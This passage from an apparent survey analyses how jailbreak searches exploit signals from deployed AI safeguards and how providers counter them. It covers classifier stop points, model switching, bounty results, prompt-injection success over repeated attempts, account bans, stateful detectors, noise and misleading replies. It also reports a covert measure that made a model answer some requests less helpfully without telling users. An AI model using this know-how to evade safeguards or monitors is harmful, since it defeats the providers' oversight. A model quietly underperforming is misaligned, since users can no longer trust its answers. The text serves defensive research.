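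A classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it can reveal more than a yes or no. If one answer stops after 10 tokens and another after 200, the attacker can rank the two prompts even though both failed. The prompts would look identical if the service blocked both answers before the first word. An answer that could stop at any of 500 points, or finish, has 501 possible outcomes, so each query could reveal up to 9 bits.

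The actual amount is smaller because some outcomes are much more common than others. If 90% of answers stop before the first word and the rest are equally likely to stop at any of 100 later points, the outcome has an entropy of 1.13 bits. A plain success or failure on prompt A has 0.0015 bits. Only part of this information is about how close a prompt is to working, because a prompt that gets the model to begin with a long, harmless introduction also delays the stop. A search for later stops could therefore produce longer introductions instead of jailbreaks.

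Anthropic tells customers to discard partial answers, but an attacker can read them. The service leaves out the partial text when a customer isn't streaming and has arranged for another model to take over. It still reports how many tokens the first model wrote, because the customer pays for them, so an attacker learns roughly where the answer stopped.

OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer until an additional check is complete, so the user sees none of an answer that fails. The wait may still be informative, because OpenAI displays a notice that the request needs additional safety checks. The user can then distinguish an immediate answer, an answer after a check, and no answer. A prompt that triggers a check and then passes may be close to the boundary between answered and refused prompts, where a yes-or-no search yields the most information.

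A persistent attacker can lose this signal. After an account sends many risky requests, OpenAI may run the check on everything it sends, including harmless questions, so the attacker can't learn anything about a particular prompt from the notice. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes such checks for ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and the developer interface. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain may still see a streamed answer stop midway with an error.

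Providers can also charge for refusals. As of September 2026, Anthropic bills for requests about biology, competing AI models or the extraction of reasoning even when its classifiers block them before any output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose these categories because they have few false alarms. Blocked cybersecurity requests remain free unless the model has already begun to answer. Charging doesn't change how many queries a search needs, but it adds most to the cost of searches that learn from refusals, because nearly all their queries fail.

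### Switching to a weaker model

A service can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. An attacker who can see the switch learns as much as they would from a refusal code. If the switch is hidden, they have to guess from the answer whether the classifier flagged the prompt.

Suppose the stronger model answers some kind of question correctly 60% of the time and the weaker one 40%, and the attacker can check the answers. If both models are equally likely to have answered, one checked answer provides 0.029 bits about which one did, compared with 1 bit from a visible label. Without the label, the attacker needs about 65 answers to identify the model with a 5% chance of error, whichever model it is. Fewer would be enough if the models differed noticeably in speed or style, or if only one of them could answer a particular question. Log-probabilities could also reveal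 the switch, since Chauvin and colleagues use them to detect changes in a model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a visible switch for flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it also had a hidden measure for requests about building advanced AI. Fable 5 itself would answer these less helpfully than it could, without telling users. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Many researchers objected, and the next day the company apologized and said it would make the measure visible.

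Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the Claude apps show a notice explaining the switch and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Flagged requests about biology or AI development currently go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Claude Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from either. In the developer interface, customers have to turn switching on, and the response then names both models and the policy area.

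OpenAI also discloses when it switches models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. The request log named the model that answered, but at first only a test version of the command-line tool showed an on-screen notice. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead let users choose whether to retry with a faster, weaker model and said this control would not switch models silently.

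These systems therefore usually give an attacker a clear yes-or-no signal, the same kind that Davies and colleagues used to find universal jailbreaks automatically. Hiding this signal would slow such a search, but honest users would be unable to tell whether a poor answer came from a safeguard or from the model's limits.

### Public challenges and bounties

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by Constitutional Classifiers. Over about a week, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

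These totals suggest roughly one universal jailbreak per 300,000 chats, but the true rate is very uncertain because there was only one success. Even if every chat had been an independent attempt with the same chance of success, a 95% interval would run from about one in 54,000 to one in 12 million. A chat can also contain several messages, so there were probably more queries than chats.

The chats were not independent, because each participant had about 885 on average and presumably used many of them to vary the same few ideas. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of chats per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. If *r* were only 0.1, the 300,000 chats would provide about as much information as 3,400 independent ones.

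Differences between participants matter just as much. The average participant spent 11 hours on the challenge. If all 339 were equally skilled, the results would suggest that finding a universal jailbreak takes about 3,700 hours of work. But the results would look the same if one participant could find a universal jailbreak in 20 hours and the others never could. The total hours can't distinguish these cases, and a developer worried about the most skilled attackers needs to know which is true.

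In an earlier bounty, 183 participants spent a total of more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The classifiers in that test were stricter and refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use, so Anthropic revised them before the public challenge. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak, and the difference may be due to the revised classifiers, a different group of participants, or chance.

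Later versions have also held up well against people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in about 10 minutes on one model and in more than 7 hours on another, released six months later. This comparison is more informative than one between two public events because the experts came from the same organization, though their methods may also have changed.

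An efficient attack may exist even when human testers fail to find one, as the automated search by Davies and colleagues demonstrated. Challenge results measure the defence only against the methods people tried, so a better search method can make the old figures obsolete even if the model hasn't changed.

### Competitions and repeated attempts

Larger competitions have mostly tested AI agents, which can use tools and act on a user's behalf. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a public competition with 22 agents and 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. For most of the forbidden behaviours, nearly all the agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 queries.

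The 3% overall success rate doesn't measure a new attacker's chance of succeeding on the first attempt, because participants chose which agents to attack, dropped ideas that failed and reused those that worked. Sending a few successful attacks many times can raise the rate, while long experiments on the hardest agents lower it. The range of 10 to 100 queries is more useful for estimating an attacker's effort, but it omits what the attacker learned beforehand.

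Developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, sometimes give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate for prompt injection rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63% after 100. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results for prompt injection when the model operates a computer through its screen. Without additional safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With them, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

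Without safeguards, 21.4% of cases withstood 200 attempts. These cases must have been much harder than average, or impossible for that attack. The safeguards doubled the share that survived to 42.9%, but the figures don't show how many more attempts would have broken the surviving cases.

Both sets of figures are for prompt injection, so they don't show how many attempts a jailbreak takes. The two cards also used different tests, so their rates don't measure progress from one model to the next. The figures don't show how much feedback helps an attacker either. An attacker who revises each attempt after reading the last reply may do much better than one who sends 100 prepared attacks, so a success rate after 100 attempts is clear only if the card specifies which kind of attacker was tested.

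## Bans, detection and misleading answers

The query counts so far give every query equal weight, but a provider can slow, suspend or ban an account that sends a blocked request. A blocked query then sets the attacker back far more than one that passes unnoticed. If the service closes the account after ten attempts, a success rate measured after 200 is little help in predicting whether the attack will work.

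### What a flagged query costs

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, count the two kinds of query separately. A query is flagged if the classifier labels it as bad content. The cost of an attack is then

*Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged,

where *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query and *c*_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. Facebook's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations but let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. From such rules, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

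In tests of label-only attacks on ResNet-50, a query counted as flagged if the model gave the image its original label. At least half of each attack's queries were flagged. Some of the attacks were then redesigned to draw fewer flags. Finding the decision boundary to one part in 10,000 by repeated halving takes about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. Approaching the boundary from the unflagged side in small steps draws only one flag but can take 10,000 queries.

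The table gives median counts for reaching the same size of change. The totals for the redesigned attacks are the original counts multiplied by the published ratios, and the last two columns use the cost formula with *c*₀ = 1.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 | Cost if a flag costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 5.0 million | 49.8 million |
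| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 3.8 million | 38.4 million |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 1.5 million | 15.3 million |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 1.0 million | 9.5 million |
| OPT, redesigned | about 1.7 million | 686 | 2.4 million | 8.5 million |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 1.1 million | 611 | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |

The four original attacks rank in the same order by flags as by total queries. The redesigned attacks rank last by total queries but first if one flag counts as much as 10,000 queries. The redesigned version of OPT, the least efficient original attack, overtakes HopSkipJump once a flag counts as much as about 6,300 queries.

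Flagged and unflagged queries both still matter. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also expensive. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flags are enough to alert a defender.

A jailbreak search can make less use of this trade-off, because it can't approach a boundary from the safe side until one of its attempts has succeeded. If a classifier blocks nearly every early attempt, the number of flags is close to the total number of queries.

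### From flags to accounts

Suppose a search needs 100,000 flagged queries, the service bans an account after 50 flags, and a ban on one account doesn't affect the others. The attacker needs 2,000 accounts. The queries cost $50 at 0.05 cents each, while the accounts cost $2,000 at $1 each or $20,000 at $10 each. Under these assumptions, the accounts cost more than the queries if each account costs more than 2.5 cents.

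Bans also increase the effect of hiding scores. In the image experiments, hiding scores multiplied the number of queries by 15 to 230. If a search with scores drew 1,000 flags, it would use up 20 accounts under the same rule. If hiding scores multiplied the flags by the same factors, the search would use up 300 to 4,600 accounts.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the yes-or-no search that found universal jailbreaks against two deployed classifiers, drew many flags. Its developers avoided the expense of replacing banned accounts because they ran it on accounts exempt from bans. One of the attacks used 660,000 queries, which cost $330. If half of them had been flagged and each account had been banned after 50 flags, the attack would have required 6,600 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts would have cost 20 times as much as the queries.

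### Recognizing a search by its queries

A provider can also try to detect the search for a jailbreak, because most searches send long series of nearly identical queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector for image classifiers. It stores each user's recent queries and uses a neural network to convert every image to 256 numbers, which are similar for images that look alike. The detector raises an alarm if the average distance between a new image and the 50 most similar earlier ones falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images in a random stream would raise an alarm.

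Targeted attacks still succeeded every time, but the Boundary Attack set off 288 alarms in 14,720 queries on average, and the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues set off 6,377 in 325,200. Both rates are about one alarm every 51 queries, close to the maximum the design allows, since the detector first needs 50 queries for comparison. If every alarm closes an account, altering a single image requires hundreds or thousands of accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a newer detector that also tracks how the classifier's probabilities change over a series of queries. The paper reports a detection rate of 100% with 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for other leading detectors.

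Text is harder to monitor because attackers can reword their requests and many ordinary users ask similar questions. Recent systems use a language model to review groups of related queries, including queries from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed one to catch cyberattacks split into innocent-looking tasks across several accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, adapted the design to detect jailbreak searches and tested it on 35 harmful requests.

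| Test | Judging each conversation or query alone | Judging related ones together |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 10 ordinary conversations per harmful one | 75.0% of attacks caught, 2.72% false alarms | 81.1% to 87.2% caught, 2.35% to 3.09% false alarms |
| Brown and colleagues, 100 ordinary conversations per harmful one | 55% caught, 1.47% false alarms | 65.8% caught, 1.47% false alarms |
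| Sabolić and colleagues, Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% of requests broken | 0% broken |
| Sabolić and colleagues, PAIR | 80% of requests broken | 9% broken |
| Sabolić and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 0.35% blocked | 3.5% blocked |

In the system that Sabolić and colleagues tested, the reviewing model examines a group once it contains five queries. If the model classifies the group as harmful, the service blocks every later query that falls into that group. The attacker then gets the same reply whatever they change, so they learn nothing from it. Opening new accounts doesn't help, because the groups include queries from all users.

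The same rule also blocks innocent questions that fall into a blocked group, which explains the tenfold rise in blocked ordinary prompts. If each of these blocks counted as a flag and the service banned accounts after 50 flags, an average user would lose their account after about 1,400 prompts, instead of about 14,000 when the classifier judges each query alone. Even a low false-alarm rate affects many people when attacks are rare. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 ordinary ones, a 1.47% rate stops about 400 ordinary conversations.

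Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of their system for two months, using more than 1,000 user identities. The system caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people reused variants of the same attack across accounts. However, Sabolić and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to such detectors have defeated them on both images and text.

### Adding noise

A provider can also make the replies less reliable. Suppose an attacker asks the same yes-or-no question *N* times and takes the majority answer, and each answer is right with probability ½ + γ. On average, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 2γ*N*, but chance shifts this lead by about √*N*. The majority is reliable only when 2γ*N* is at least about twice √*N*, so *N* must grow in proportion to 1/γ².

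| Share of answers that are right | γ | Repeats for a 5% chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.10 | about 65 |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 270 |
| 51% | 0.01 | about 6,800 |

The same factor appears in an earlier bound for smooth convex functions, of order *dA*/γ² comparisons, which Richtárik and Mahran cite. Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent.

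Noise also makes bans and detection more effective because the attacker has to repeat queries. If only 60% of the answers were right, a search that needs 1,000 comparisons would have to repeat each one 65 times, for a total of 65,000 queries. If half of those queries were flagged and each account were banned after 50 flags, the attacker would need 650 accounts. Similarity detectors are also designed to catch this kind of repetition.

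A provider can't add much noise to the decision to answer or refuse. Reversing 40% of those decisions would let many harmful requests through and block many harmless ones. Refusing a random 5% of acceptable prompts would inconvenience honest users but barely slow an attacker, because a working jailbreak would still succeed on 95% of tries. Noise does less harm in outputs that few customers need, such as exact log-probabilities.

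### False successes

A service can also mislead an attacker about whether an attack has succeeded. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes ProAct, a defence that answers suspected attacks with harmless text resembling a successful jailbreak. Some replies put innocuous content into Morse code or another encoding. If the attacker's automated judge accepts such a reply as a success, the search stops and the attacker has nothing useful.

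*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) treats misleading replies as false positives by the attacker's judge. It derives limits on the attack success rate from the error rates of the defence and the judge and from the number of apparent successes the attacker can verify.

Suppose the model gives a misleading reply every time prompt A fails, and the judge accepts a tenth of those replies. Prompt A works once in 10,000 tries, so the attacker gets about 1,000 false successes for each real one. The 10,000 queries cost $5 at 0.05 cents each, but checking the results at $1 each costs about $1,000. This defence is therefore strongest where checking a reply requires an expert or a laboratory, and weak where anyone can quickly recognize a fake.

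The defence first has to identify an attack, and it will sometimes mistake an ordinary prompt for one. A user who is refused by mistake knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately useless answer may believe it. If the defence wrongly suspected 0.35% of ordinary prompts, 35 in every 10,000 would get such an answer.

### Defences that learn during an attack

The optimization theorems assume that the function does not change during the search. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that a fixed defence gives attackers an advantage, because they learn from every attempt while most defences retain nothing from them. In its tests, two adaptive attacks got past both fixed defences.

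*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) tests a defence that changes during an attack. A small model rewrites each prompt before the target receives it. When the target refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriting model to make refusal more likely for similar prompts. It also retrains the rewriting model on earlier examples, including harmless ones, to keep the rewrites from gradually making the target refuse everything.

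The table averages the success rates of four attacks on GPT-4o mini and five on each of the other models, with Llama Guard as the judge.

| Target | No defence | Fixed rewriting model | Rewriting model that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

The effect on ordinary users was measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts human-written answers to harmless questions. Both rewriting defences improved GPT-4o mini's perplexity, from 6.8 with no defence to 5.7 with the fixed rewriting model and 5.9 with the one that kept learning during the attack. Two older defences worsened it to 9.2 and 9.5.

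Perplexity doesn't show how often the system refuses harmless requests, which matters because the system learns from every refusal, including mistaken ones. The continual training also requires extra computation, which Kaneko and colleagues warn could be a problem for services that must respond quickly. In their tests PAIR stopped after 20 attempts and TAP after 40 prompts, so the results don't show whether the defence would hold against hundreds of thousands of queries.

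### Refusing to compare prompts

A developer could also train a model not to say which of two prompts is more likely to get past its safeguards. GPT-4o mini already refused such questions in the jailbreak tests of Zhang and colleagues, which left their search with no usable signal. They suggest that providers train other models to refuse them too and restrict statements of confidence on security-sensitive questions.

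It is unclear how much protection refusing to compare would add. The jailbreak searches may have succeeded largely because of the starting prompt and luck, and if so, refusing would make little difference. It would matter more for attacks with images, where the search had to rely on the comparisons. An attacker can also use a second model to score the target's replies, as PAIR does.

Zhang and colleagues warn that such a rule could interfere with legitimate uses. A company testing its own chatbot may need to know which wording is likely to cause a refusal, and a moderator may need to know which of two messages is more dangerous. A narrow rule against comparing likely jailbreaks would affect fewer people than a general ban on stating confidence. A model that always chose the first prompt, as the smallest Qwen model did with pictures, would also give an attacker no information, but unlike a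 refusal, its answers would mislead honest users.

### Attacks prepared elsewhere

All these measures depend on queries that reach the provider. An attacker who develops a prompt on an open-weight model draws no flags while doing so, because no detector can observe the search. Debenedetti and colleagues make this point but add that transferred attacks succeed less often than attacks developed on the target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the limit and suggest combining their detector with training against attacks that transfer from other models.

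How much a ban helps then depends on how often the prepared prompts work. Suppose an attacker sends 50 of them from one account before losing it, and each has the same independent chance of success. If that chance is 5%, at least one prompt succeeds 92% of the time. If it is 0.1%, at least one succeeds 5% of the time. At 0.01%, this falls to 0.5%, and the attacker would need about 200 accounts on average. Bans are therefore most effective against attackers who have no good substitute for the target. If an open-weight model is capable enough to give the harmful answer, the attacker doesn't need to query the protected service.
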